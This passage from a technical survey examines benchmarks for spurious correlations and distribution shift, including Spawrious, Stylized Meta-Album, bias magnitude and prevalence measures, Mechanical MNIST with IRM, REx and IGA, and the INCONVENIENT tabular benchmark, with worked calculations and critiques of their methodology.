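| CORAL | 83.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

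CORAL penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. GroupDRO was very effective on Waterbirds but averaged 63.5% here, against 63.1% for ERM. One likely reason is that the one-to-one training data contains no images of bulldogs on dirt for GroupDRO to weight more heavily. Even with a larger network, no method exceeded 70% on the hardest setting. These scores are from 2023 and from networks of modest size, so they don't indicate how current models would do.

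The difficulty levels have little theoretical basis. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations of breed and background partly by random search, and ranked them by how badly ERM did. The levels therefore reflect difficulty for ERM specifically, and nobody has established why ERM finds some combinations harder than others.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, December 2025) increases the number of groups. It starts from 12 image datasets covering subjects such as animals, plants, objects and human actions. It takes 20 classes from each and renders every class in 20 styles using style transfer, which redraws a picture with the colours and textures of another. This gives 400 groups per dataset and 4,800 in total, compared with four in Waterbirds. In the larger edition, the smallest group has 56 images and the largest 1,645. Users create a bias by choosing how many images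 of each group to include, for example mostly warm-coloured wild animals and mostly cold-coloured domestic ones.

The ranking of algorithms changed as the number of groups grew, so a ranking from Waterbirds may not carry over to a problem with dozens of groups. Simple balancing and methods that use group labels remained competitive, as they had been on earlier benchmarks. Mussard and colleagues also found that, when there were many groups, tuning on several of the worst groups together gave better final worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single worst one.

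The justification for using style transfer is that it imitates natural variation, such as different stains on tissue slides or different seasons in aerial photographs. The imitation works only if the subject remains recognisable, which is harder to defend for the texture datasets in the collection because style transfer changes texture.

### What the designer gains and gives up

A designer who adds the spurious feature can take measurements that are usually impossible with real bias. Arjovsky and colleagues could remove colour completely and measure how well a network performs without it, but Zech and colleagues could not remove the hospital cues spread across their X-rays. The designer can also produce as many rare cases as the test requires.

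The first drawback is that an added feature tends to be easy to separate from the real one. A digit's colour has no effect on its shape, and a bird pasted onto a background has a sharp boundary. In an X-ray, however, the scanner and the patient's condition affect the same pixels, so a method that works by separating unrelated visual cues may not help.

Constructing images artificially can also leave artifacts in them. A pasted bird may not match the lighting of its surroundings. An image generator may draw a breed differently depending on the location named in the prompt, and checking that an image's caption contains "dog" does not confirm the breed. Networks can learn these artifacts, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the background caused the errors. Waterbirds and similar datasets therefore need separate validity checks.

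Another drawback is that collected data may not contain biases as strong as the correlations in these benchmarks. The correlation holds for 80% to 90%, 95% or 97% of training examples, depending on the benchmark, and for 100% in the many-to-many version of Spawrious. Designers choose high rates so that ERM fails clearly.

### Measuring the strength and reach of a bias

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, which they revised in 2025, proposed two measures for comparing artificial and real datasets. Bias magnitude describes a single value a of the spurious feature s, such as "water background". It is the divergence between the overall distribution of the label y and its distribution among records with that value:

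magnitude(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | s = a)) = Σ P(y) ln[ P(y) / P(y | s = a) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Earlier researchers often used P(y | s = a) alone, which is misleading when one label is common. If 95% of all records have label 0, about 95% of the records with any irrelevant feature value will also have label 0, so the value will look strongly biased.

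For a balanced label, suppose 95% of the records with a given feature value have label 1. The magnitude is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83 nats

Now suppose 10% of all records have label 1, and the rate rises to 15% among those with the feature value:

0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.85) = −0.04 + 0.05 = 0.01 nats

The second case is a 50% increase in risk, which would matter in medicine or lending, but its magnitude is about 1/76 of the first case's.

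Bias prevalence describes the whole dataset. It is the share of records whose feature value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(s = a), over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ

In Waterbirds, the magnitudes are about 1.0 for water and 0.4 for land, based on approximate group sizes. Both exceed the threshold of 0.1, and every image has one background or the other, so the prevalence is 1. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, each breed's own background never occurs with another breed, so the formula divides by zero and the magnitude is infinite.

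Kuang and colleagues found much lower prevalence in two collected datasets than in the usual benchmarks. They examined gender and skateboards in COCO, a large set of photographs from the internet, and race and risk level in COMPAS, which contains risk ratings from commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the benchmarks. Most records in the two collected datasets are therefore neutral, meaning that their feature value helps little in predicting the label.

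### Why high prevalence needs special proportions

Kuang and colleagues argue that this difference follows from arithmetic. Take a label and a spurious feature that are each either present or absent. The label's overall rate is the average of its rates among records with and without the feature, so a rise in one must balance a fall in the other:

share with feature × rise in label rate = share without feature × fall in label rate

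Suppose half of all records have the label, 10% have the feature, and 95% of those with the feature have the label. The label rate is 45 points above average among records with the feature, so it must be 5 points below average among the other 90%. The magnitude is 0.83 for records with the feature and 0.005 for those without it. Only the first exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 0.1, the share of records with the feature. The feature's absence would be as informative as its presence only if the feature were about as common as the label.

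Near-total correlation in both directions requires the two frequencies to match closely, but a moderate bias can be widespread without a close match. In their proof, Kuang and colleagues express each shift in the label rate as a fraction of the largest possible shift, and require this fraction to exceed a threshold for both feature values. For a balanced label, their bounds allow the feature to occur in 9% to 91% of records when the threshold is 0.1, but only 47% to 53% when it is 0.9.

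A feature that closely matches the label can still have low prevalence if both are rare. Suppose each occurs in 5% of records, and the label rate is 90.5% with the feature and 0.5% without it. The magnitude is about 2.0 for the feature's presence but only 0.07 for its absence, so at a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 0.05. High prevalence therefore also requires fairly even proportions, which designers can arrange but collected data often lack. This result is partly due to the choice of measure, under which records without the feature count as neutral even though the label is ten times rarer among them than average.

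### Debiasing methods under weaker bias

To test methods on more realistic data, Kuang and colleagues added two bias distributions to the usual one. They used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which the background, not the digit, has one of ten colours. In the usual distribution, called high magnitude and high prevalence, each colour appears with its own digit 98% of the time. The high-magnitude, low-prevalence distribution links only one colour to a digit, also 98% of the time. The low-magnitude, low-prevalence distribution links all ten colours to digits, but 50% of the time.

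These names don't fit a threshold of 0.1. If all digits and colours are equally common, the definitions give the following values:

| Distribution | Magnitude, linked colours | Magnitude, other colours | Prevalence at 0.1 | Prevalence at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 3.20 | None | 1 | 1 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 3.20 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 0.37 | None | 1 | 0 |

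The nine other colours in the second row have a magnitude of 0.29 because one digit almost never appears with them. All three test distributions have a prevalence of 1 at the threshold where COCO had 0.08 and COMPAS had 0.15. They are less biased than the usual benchmark, but more biased than the datasets that inspired them.

Even so, the change was enough to upset several methods. Kuang and colleagues concentrated on methods that work without labels for the spurious feature. One of these is Learning from Failure, which trains two networks. It expects the first to learn the easy spurious feature and so make errors on records that contradict it. The second network then gives each record the weight

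first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

This gives more weight to the records that the first network got wrong. When most records are neutral, however, the first network learns the digits from them and makes few errors. Neutral records then get low weights, and the second network loses much of the data from which it could learn the digits without interference from colour.

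Kuang and colleagues' remedy is to cut up and shuffle the images shown to the first network, which destroys the digits' shapes but leaves the colours. On a test set with balanced colours, the average accuracies were:

| Training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | With shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
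| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure beats ERM in the first row but loses to it by more than 20 points in the others. Three related methods also fall below ERM on both distributions with weaker bias. A benchmark with only the first row would have favoured a method that performs much worse than ERM when the bias is weak or absent, and users often don't know how strong the bias in their data is.

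The remedy mostly repairs the damage without improving on ordinary training. Under weaker bias, its clearest advantage over ERM is on the images whose colour contradicts the digit (second row), where it scored 90.5% against 85.2%. The user must also know which property of the input to destroy, which is simple for digits because shape alone identifies them. The gains were smaller on photographs with more complex content, where shape, texture and colour all help to identify the object.

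### How far a few datasets can support the claim

Kuang and colleagues conclude that real biases are low in both magnitude and prevalence, but their numerical evidence at the 0.1 threshold covers only one pair of attributes in each of two datasets. They picked these datasets because other researchers had already found bias in them. That makes the low figures more striking, but two examples cannot establish what is typical. A dataset with dozens of attributes has many possible spurious features, and some may be far more prevalent than the one examined.

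However, in CelebA, one of their own examples, heavy make-up and gender form the same pattern as in the artificial benchmarks, with most records in the two matching groups. They acknowledge this in an appendix, where they also plot race and income in a census dataset and age and creditworthiness in a German credit dataset. Neither of these two datasets shows the pattern.

The chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled are another exception. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH images and about 10% of images overall, so the magnitudes are roughly 0.15 for Mount Sinai and 0.13 for NIH. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1, because both magnitudes exceed the threshold and every image comes from one of the two hospitals. Kuang and colleagues rule out this combination of low magnitude and high prevalence because they consider high magnitude a precondition for high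 prevalence. But it can arise whenever researchers merge sources with different base rates, because every record has a source.

Existing methods also had mixed results in their experiments on collected data. They tested Just Train Twice, which trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
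|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 50.9% | 59.5% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 76.4% | 73.0% | 78.7% |

Just Train Twice improved accuracy on the worst group in two of the three datasets, although it reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.8% to 80.5%. These results do not support a general claim that existing methods fail on real bias. They suggest that an artificial benchmark should include cases with weak bias and no bias as well as near-total bias. They also suggest that its designers should report prevalence at several thresholds, because the same dataset can look full of bias at one threshold and almost free of it at another.

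## Drawing a biased sample by a known rule

A designer can also create a misleading correlation by keeping some records and discarding others, without altering any of them. A formula sets the direction and strength of the bias. This is closer to ordinary sampling bias than colouring digits is, because the sample differs from the population only in which records were kept.

### A selection rule for synthetic variables

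Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that later benchmarks borrowed. Their main example has ten features. Five stable features, S, determine the outcome, and five unstable features, V, have no effect on it. In the simplest version, S and V are independent before selection. The outcome is

Y = f(S) + noise

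f(S) = S₁/3 − 2S₂/3 + S₃ − S₄/3 + 2S₅/3 + S₁S₂S₃

They then kept each generated record with probability

P = |r|^(−5|f(S) − sign(r)V₅|)

Here sign(r) is 1 when r is positive and −1 when it is negative. A positive r favours records in which V₅ is close to f(S), so the two rise together in the sample, while a negative r favours records in which V₅ is close to −f(S). The bias gets stronger as |r| increases from 1 towards 3.

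The rule uses f(S), which excludes the noise, so selection depends only on the features and causes covariate shift. A model of the right form would be unaffected in large samples, but the models in this experiment were linear and had no term for the product S₁S₂S₃. In a biased sample V₅ carries information about that missing product, so a linear regression gives V₅ a nonzero coefficient when the correct value is zero. When r changes sign, that coefficient makes the predictions worse.

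As a remedy, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues proposed decorrelated weighting regression, which learns a weight for each training record so that the features become nearly uncorrelated, and fits the linear model to the weighted records. They trained it on 2,000 records and tested it on samples, some with positive r and some with negative r. They measured root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The table gives the average RMSE over the test samples and its standard deviation across them.

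| Training r | Ordinary regression: average | Standard deviation | Decorrelated: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.486 | 0.058 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 1.7 | 0.514 | 0.090 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.144 | 0.476 | 0.008 |

When trained at r = 1.7, the decorrelated model did worse than ordinary regression on tests with r above 1.3, where V₅ was still a useful proxy for the missing product. It did much better on tests with r below −1.3. The averages therefore depend on how many reversed samples the designer includes.

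*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule with binary features and adds a simpler one for yes-no labels. The simpler rule keeps a record with probability r if V₅ equals the label and 1 − r otherwise. The collector in population A follows this rule with r = 0.9.

The simpler rule causes a different type of shift, in which P(Y | X) changes, because the label contains noise and selecting on it is not the same as selecting on the features. At r = 0.85, selection multiplies the odds of label 1 by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, wherever V₅ is 1, and divides them by the same factor wherever V₅ is 0. Even a model of exactly the right form would learn the wrong relationship. A designer who borrows one of these rules should check whether it selects on the noisy outcome or only on the part that the features determine.

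### Mechanical MNIST

Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, applied the regression rule to simulated materials. They wanted regression tasks because problems in mechanics usually involve predicting quantities, whereas most OOD benchmarks involve predicting categories. They slightly overstated this gap by describing all ten *Wilds* datasets as classification problems, when one of them, PovertyMap, involves predicting a continuous wealth index from satellite images.

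Their data come from Mechanical MNIST, a collection that treats each handwritten digit as a square block of material with 28 × 28 cells. A formula turns the brightness b of each pixel, from 0 to 255, into the stiffness E of a cell:

E = (b/255)(s − 1) + 1

With s = 100, the background has a stiffness of 1 and the brightest parts of the digit have a stiffness of 100. A simulation stretches the block in both directions by half its side length and calculates the change in strain energy, the elastic energy stored in the material. The network receives the 784 stiffness values and has to predict this change.

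These maps have no coloured background or hospital token to serve as a spurious feature. Yuan and colleagues used the block's total stiffness instead, the sum of all 784 values. They call it an implicit spurious feature, because it isn't a separate input but a network can easily compute it. They standardised total stiffness V and energy y by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The means are 10,925 for V and 567.5 for y, and the standard deviations are 3,361 and 47.35. The selection probability is

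P = |r|^(−5|y − sign(r)V|)

For a block whose total stiffness is 1 standard deviation above average and whose energy is 0.8 standard deviations above average, the distance at r = 15 is |y − V| = 0.2, so P = 15⁻¹ = 0.067. At r = −2, the distance is |y + V| = 1.8, so P = 2⁻⁹ = 0.002.

| r | Use | Records | P at distance 0.2 | P at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Training | 9,800 | 0.067 | 0.0000013 |
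| −2 | Training | 200 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| −5 | Test | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.00032 |
| −10 | Test | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | Test | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

Yuan and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, so only their ratios matter. At r = 15, a record with y exactly equal to V is about 760,000 times as likely to be drawn as one at distance 1. At r = −2, a record with y equal to −V is only 32 times as likely. Energy therefore rises almost in step with total stiffness in 98% of the training data. In the other 2%, energy tends to fall as stiffness rises, but the relationship is looser. Yuan and colleagues held back a fifth of each training environment for validation.

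Setting r to 1 gives every record the same chance of being selected, so the test set drawn this way is a reference sample of the original collection. It measures how much biased sampling harms a model when the target population stays fixed. The other two test sets are biased in the opposite direction from most of the training data, and show how a model would perform in a different population.

The bias is hard to see in the inputs alone. Along the main direction in which the stiffness maps vary, the r = 15 training data have a mean of −1.4 and the reference sample has a mean of 65.1, but the standard deviation is over 210 in both.

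The rule selects on energy, which is the label, but it does not cause concept shift. The simulation has no noise, so a given stiffness map always produces the same energy, and selecting on energy also selects on the map. P(Y | X) is therefore the same in all five environments, and a sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn the correct function from the biased data. This means the dataset cannot be used to test how a method copes when selection changes P(Y | X).

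### Sampling with or without replacement

Yuan and colleagues do not state whether the same record could be drawn more than once, which matters because they took a large sample with a very selective rule. Papers with Code's *Mechanical MNIST* page lists 60,000 training and 10,000 test simulations. If V and y are roughly normal with a correlation of 0.56 (an estimate explained below), the values of P at r = 15 add up to only about 3,700 over 60,000 records, far less than the sample size of 9,800.

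Drawing with replacement would then produce only about 5,900 different records, and about four in ten draws would be repeats. A random split would put copies of some training records in the validation set and make the validation error too low. Drawing without replacement would avoid the repeats, but the records closest to y = V would run out, so later draws would come from further away and the bias would be weaker than expected for r = 15. Anyone reusing the dataset can check which method was used by searching for duplicates.

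### The penalties in IRM, REx and IGA

Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with three invariance methods. Each minimises the sum of the losses in the training environments plus a weighted penalty.

| Method | Penalty | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Σₑ ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 | Rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any environment |
| REx | Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) | The loss is the same in every environment |
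| IGA | trace Var(∇θ R¹, …, ∇θ Rᵐ) | The loss has the same gradient in every environment |

Here Rᵉ is the loss in environment e, m is the number of environments, Φ is the network's output and θ stands for all its parameters.

IRM's penalty is the same as on Colored MNIST. With squared error, the gradient in each environment is −2 times the average of Φ(y − Φ).

Risk extrapolation (REx) extends GroupDRO by allowing some weights to be negative, though they still add up to 1. If the losses in two environments are 30 and 50, GroupDRO minimises the higher one, 50. With a minimum weight of −1, REx minimises 2 × 50 − 1 × 30 = 70, so it also penalises the gap between the losses. The practical version instead penalises the variance of the losses, which is easier to minimise.

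IGA (inter-gradient alignment) penalises differences between the loss gradients in different environments. Its penalty is the variance of each parameter's gradient across environments, summed over all parameters. The penalty grows if raising a parameter would reduce the loss in one environment and increase it in another. IGA requires the most computation of the three methods because it needs gradients for every parameter. IRM needs them only for the dummy multiplier w, and REx's penalty needs no extra gradients.

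All three penalties vanish if a network fits every training record exactly, whether it has learned the physics or memorised the records, because the losses and gradients are then zero in every environment. GroupDRO had the same problem on Waterbirds. Here the training error was already small under ERM, with an RMSE of 3.90 for the better network compared with an energy standard deviation of 42.55, so there was little error for the penalties to act on.

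The ERM baseline may also be stronger than usual. Yuan and colleagues define it as the sum of the losses in the two environments, rather than the average over all records. If each environment's loss is an average, as is usual, the 160 training records at r = −2 together count as much as the 7,840 at r = 15, so each record with the reversed relationship has 49 times the weight of one at r = 15. This is a form of group balancing, which accounted for most of GroupDRO's gain on Waterbirds.

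### Errors under biased sampling

Yuan and colleagues tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the map as a list of 784 numbers, and a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network that detects local patterns. They trained each network from 15 random starting points, averaged the 15 predictions for each block, and calculated the RMSE of that average.

| Network and method | Validation | Test: r = −5 | Test: r = −10 | Test: r = 1 |
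|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, ERM | 11.96 | 29.54 | 26.63 | 29.21 |
| MLP, IRM | 11.05 | 29.00 | 25.51 | 28.08 |
| MLP, REx | 7.77 | 25.85 | 21.29 | 22.99 |
| MLP, IGA | 7.15 | 16.25 | 15.91 | 18.24 |
| LeNet, ERM | 5.41 | 10.97 | 10.89 | 13.22 |
| LeNet, IRM | 5.74 | 10.96 | 10.92 | 13.02 |
| LeNet, REx | 5.30 | 11.17 | 11.06 | 13.53 |
| LeNet, IGA | 6.21 | 10.28 | 10.08 | 11.74 |

Changing the network helped more than changing the training method. LeNet trained with ERM had lower errors on every test than the MLP trained with any method. IGA reduced the MLP's test errors by 38% to 45%, but LeNet's by only 6% to 11%, and LeNet's gain partly depends on averaging 15 networks. For single LeNets, IGA lowered the mean test error from 11.42 to 11.16 at r = −5, from 11.33 to 10.99 at r = −10, and from 13.60 to 12.59 at r = 1.

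Validation error poorly predicted which LeNet would do best on the tests. REx had the lowest validation error but the highest error on all three tests, while IGA had the highest validation error but the lowest test errors. The validation data come from the same two biased environments as the training data, so choosing between models needs its own rules.

The researchers repeated the experiment with handwritten letters in place of digits. IGA again reduced the MLP's error on the representative test, from 42.42 to 33.28. It barely changed LeNet's error, which went from 28.27 to 27.91, and IRM and REx slightly increased LeNet's error.

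### Whether total stiffness explains the errors

Yuan and colleagues attribute the mismatch between validation and test results to the spurious correlation. LeNet did worst on the representative test, although one might expect a network that relies on total stiffness to do worst on the reversed tests. But the spread of the energies differs between the tests, which affects the comparison.

| Test | Standard deviation of energy | LeNet ERM error ÷ standard deviation | MLP ERM error ÷ standard deviation |
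|---|---|---|---|
| r = −5 | 22.45 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| r = −10 | 22.27 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| r = 1 | 47.57 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Both networks had larger errors relative to the spread on the reversed tests. A ratio above 1 means the MLP was less accurate than predicting the average energy for every block. The higher ratios are consistent with reliance on total stiffness but don't prove it, because any source of error that adds about 11 units everywhere would also give a higher ratio where the spread is smaller.

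A more direct comparison is with the error of a model that uses only total stiffness. Such a model would predict y = V, because y is close to V in most of the training data. On the reversed tests y is close to −V, so each prediction would miss by about twice the block's distance from the average energy, giving an RMSE of about 2 × 22.4, or 45.

The stiffness-only model's error on the representative test depends on ρ, the correlation between V and y in the whole collection, which can be estimated from the standard deviations of y. If V and y are roughly jointly normal, the standard deviation of y among records with y close to −V is √((1 − ρ)/2) times its value in the whole collection. The observed ratio is 22.27/47.35 = 0.47, which gives ρ of about 0.56. As a check, records with y close to V should then have a standard deviation of √((1 + 0.56)/2) × 47.35, or about 42, and the training data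 have 42.55. With ρ = 0.56, the model's RMSE on the representative test is √(2 − 2ρ) × 47.35, or about 44.

A network that relied entirely on total stiffness would have almost the same error on all three tests, so LeNet's higher error on the representative test does not rule out some reliance on V. But LeNet's errors of 11 to 13 are only 24% to 30% of the stiffness-only model's, so it must have learned much more than total stiffness. The MLP's errors are 60% to 66% of the stiffness-only model's, so V could explain much of them. Comparing blocks with the same true energy would be a clearer test, because a network that relies too heavily on total stiffness should overestimate the energy of the stiffer blocks and underestimate that of the softer ones.

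The estimated correlation also shows that total stiffness is a useful predictor in the target population. The physical reason is that when the edges of a block move by a fixed amount, making any cell stiffer cannot reduce the energy stored at equilibrium. Total stiffness adds up the stiffnesses of the cells, which are causes of that energy, and the biased sample exaggerates its influence by raising the correlation from about 0.56 to nearly 1. Unlike removing the colour from Colored MNIST, removing total stiffness from these maps would remove part of the correct answer.

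Yuan and colleagues did not report results for a network trained on a representative sample of the same size, but another of their experiments gives a rough substitute. In that experiment, they trained on 4,000 blocks that the biased rule had not filtered, half with s = 100 and half with s = 90. With ERM, the validation error was 10.04 for LeNet and 20.85 for the MLP. After training on a biased sample of 8,000 blocks, their errors on the representative test were 13.22 and 29.21. The bias therefore seems to have added about 3 units to LeNet's error and 8 to the MLP's. The true increase is probably larger, because a representative sample of 8,000 should give lower errors than one of 4,000.

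Comparing LeNet's test error with its validation error of 5.41 overstates the damage from biased training. Blocks whose energy closely follows their total stiffness are easier to predict than ordinary blocks, so error would rise on a representative test set even if biased training had done no harm.

### Changing the stiffness of the digit

The other two datasets from Yuan and colleagues change s instead of selecting records. Both use the training environments with s = 100 and s = 90. The covariate-shift set has tests at s = 75 and s = 50, where the digit is still so much stiffer than the background that it hardly deforms, and the energy distribution changes little. The mechanism-shift set has tests at s = 25 and s = 10, where the digit itself stretches and the average energy falls. The invariance methods helped LeNet far more here than under biased sampling.

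| LeNet method | Validation | s = 75 | s = 50 | s = 25 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.04 | 22.46 | 35.75 | 42.88 | 31.15 |
| IRM | 7.03 | 11.74 | 18.21 | 23.96 | 19.89 |
| REx | 7.10 | 8.77 | 7.94 | 7.70 | 10.59 |
| IGA | 7.11 | 10.89 | 17.12 | 21.70 | 15.79 |

REx reduced the error at s = 25 by 82%, probably in part because the training environments already include a small version of the shift. Moving from s = 100 to s = 90 changes every stiffness value in the digit but leaves the energy much the same, so a network that behaves consistently across the two should react less to the overall scale, which helps when s falls further. Under biased sampling, by contrast, the environment with the reversed relationship had only 160 training records. Some of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than invariance, because all three penalties also reduced the error on validation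 data from the training environments.

These scores depend heavily on averaging the 15 networks' predictions. At s = 25, single REx networks had a mean error of 23.12, three times the 7.70 in the table, while single ERM networks had a mean error of 45.93. With letters at s = 10, IGA's error was 31.49 for the averaged predictions, compared with 222.95 for ERM, a reduction of 86%. For single networks, IGA's error was 161.78 and ERM's was 224.47, a reduction of only about 28%. The IGA networks evidently made large errors in different directions, which cancelled out when averaged.

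All three datasets are examples of covariate shift in the strict sense, though they change the inputs in very different ways. The network receives the complete map, which includes the digit's stiffness as well as its shape, and the same simulation turns that map into an energy at every value of s. The relationship between the full input and the energy therefore never changes. Yuan and colleagues define "mechanism shift" as a change in the relationship between input and output, which would be concept shift. That definition fits if only the digit's shape is counted as the input.

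Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that findings about algorithms may not hold when P(Y | X) changes. In Mechanical MNIST, the ranking of methods changed even though P(Y | X) stayed the same. For LeNet on digits, REx was the best method when s changed and the worst under biased sampling.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that sampling bias was the most challenging of their three problems, because the invariance methods improved on ERM least there. But ERM's errors with LeNet were also much lower under sampling bias, at 11 to 13 on digits, than when s changed, at 22 to 43. The improvement may have been small partly because LeNet had already avoided most of the damage.

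## Choosing records to distort one relationship

The sampling rules behind Mechanical MNIST follow a formula, without aiming for a particular distortion. INCONVENIENT begins with a chosen distortion, such as reversing a feature's effect on the outcome, and searches for training records that produce it. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues applied the search to 200 public tabular datasets, of which 80 have a numerical output, 39 have two classes and 81 have more than two. INCONVENIENT keeps the target population fixed, unlike TableShift and WhyShift, two earlier tabular benchmarks.

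The search picks training records from one half of each dataset. The other half is the test set and represents the population.

### How the search works

1. Fit a linear regression to the whole pool, or a logistic regression if the output is a class. This gives a reference coefficient β for each feature.
2. Choose a feature and a target. Amplification multiplies β by a factor between 1.15 and 5, attenuation shrinks it to below a fraction between 0.2 and 0.9 of its size, and sign reversal makes a positive effect negative or the reverse.
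3. Give each record the score (y − ŷ) × x × w. Here ŷ is the reference model's prediction, x is the chosen feature, and w is 1 to raise the coefficient or −1 to lower it.
4. Take the highest-scoring records, starting with a set share of the pool between 10% and 90%, and refit the model to them.
5. If the new coefficient misses the target, add the next records in the ranking and refit. Each batch is a tenth of the size of the starting set. If the pool runs out, discard the attempt.

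The score works because records at high values of x pull the fitted slope up when they lie above the line and down when they lie below it. In least squares, giving record i slightly more weight moves the coefficients in proportion to (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ). The benchmark's score keeps the product of feature and residual but leaves out (XᵀX)⁻¹, which accounts for correlations between features.

Statisticians use similar influence scores to check whether a published result depends on a few records. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) measures how far an estimate can move when a small fraction of the data is dropped. Checking every subset in one simple case would take over a billion repeat analyses, or more than 33 years at one second each. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites a proof that finding the exact answer takes a lot of computation even for ordinary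 least squares. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) instead adds up the scores of individual records to predict when a result will change sign, and notes that this approximation works best for small subsets. INCONVENIENT can discard 90% of the pool, far outside that range. Refitting the model at each step shows whether the search achieved the distortion, but a failed search does not prove that no suitable subset exists.

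### Reversing a slope in ten records

Suppose the pool has ten records and one feature, x. At x = 1 the outcomes are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at x = −1 they are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. The average outcome is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, so the reference model is ŷ = x, which has a slope of 1.

Reversing the slope uses w = −1. The record (1, −1) has a residual of −1 − 1 = −2 and a score of (−2) × 1 × (−1) = 2. The record (−1, 1) has a residual of 2 and also scores 2. These two records rank first, and a line through them has a slope of −1. Adding records two at a time gives the second column below. Amplifying the slope uses w = 1, which reverses the ranking.

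| Records kept | Slope, reversal ranking | Slope, amplification ranking | R² on the whole pool, either ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.42 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

R² is the proportion of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. A starting share of 20% reverses the slope immediately, but a starting share of 80% cannot, because the slope is already 0.5 and the remaining records raise it.

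Two of the published formulas could cause problems for anyone who reimplements the search. The amplification formula requires the new coefficient to be greater than the factor times β. If β is −1 and the factor is 2, any coefficient above −2 qualifies, including the original −1, so the formula presumably needs absolute values. The attenuation score has an extra multiplier, the sign of x. In the ten-record example, this multiplier favours low outcomes at both values of x, which lowers the intercept but leaves the slope at exactly 1. It makes no difference for features that are never negative. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues obtained many attenuated samples, so either many of their features were never negative or their code differs from the formula.

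### How much performance the biased samples cost

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained seven standard methods on the biased samples: three kinds of boosted decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), random forests, an MLP, a regularised linear model, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for small tables. They subtracted each method's test score after biased training from its score after ordinary training. The average drop was 0.18 to 0.24 AUC in classification (20% to 29% in relative terms) and 0.35 to 0.45 R² in regression (53% to 82%). Simple models were no more robust than the others, and ridge regression, the regularised linear model for numerical outputs, fell from an R² of 0.524 to below 0.10.

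These averages do not show how often convenience sampling does harm, because the researchers removed every training set that reduced performance by less than 0.1. In the ten-record example, they would have removed the eight-record sample, which reduces performance by only 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08. They also removed sets with an R² below −1, which excludes some of the worst failures, and sets that did no more harm than an existing one. They do not report how many sets each rule removed.

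Another of their analyses suggests that the first rule matters a lot. It covers 7 binary and 20 regression datasets, and some of its average losses are below 0.07, so the rule cannot have applied to it. With the smallest starting share, the losses were 0.08 to 0.12 AUC and 0.09 to 0.23 R², about half the headline figures or less. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the analysis leaves out two methods that failed catastrophically.

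The reported total of about 15,500 retained training sets seems to count some sets more than once. The results table has different counts for each method, so the researchers seem to have applied the 0.1 rule to each method separately. For classification, the counts for the six methods in the table add up to about 6,500, almost exactly the reported total of 6,489. A set that harmed all six methods therefore seems to count six times, and the number of distinct sets could be as low as a few thousand. The methods' average losses are also not directly comparable, because they cover different sets. LightGBM, for example, has about 1,900 retained regression sets and ridge regression about 900.

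### Bias or a smaller sample

The comparison model trains on the whole pool, while the biased model may train on only a tenth of it. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues don't describe any step to match the sizes of the two training sets. For a dataset of 1,000 records, the pool has 500 and the smallest biased sample has 50. A model trained on 50 randomly chosen records would usually be worse than one trained on 500, so part of the reported loss comes from having less data. This affects much of the benchmark, since more than half of CatBoost's retained regression sets started from the top 10% of the pool.

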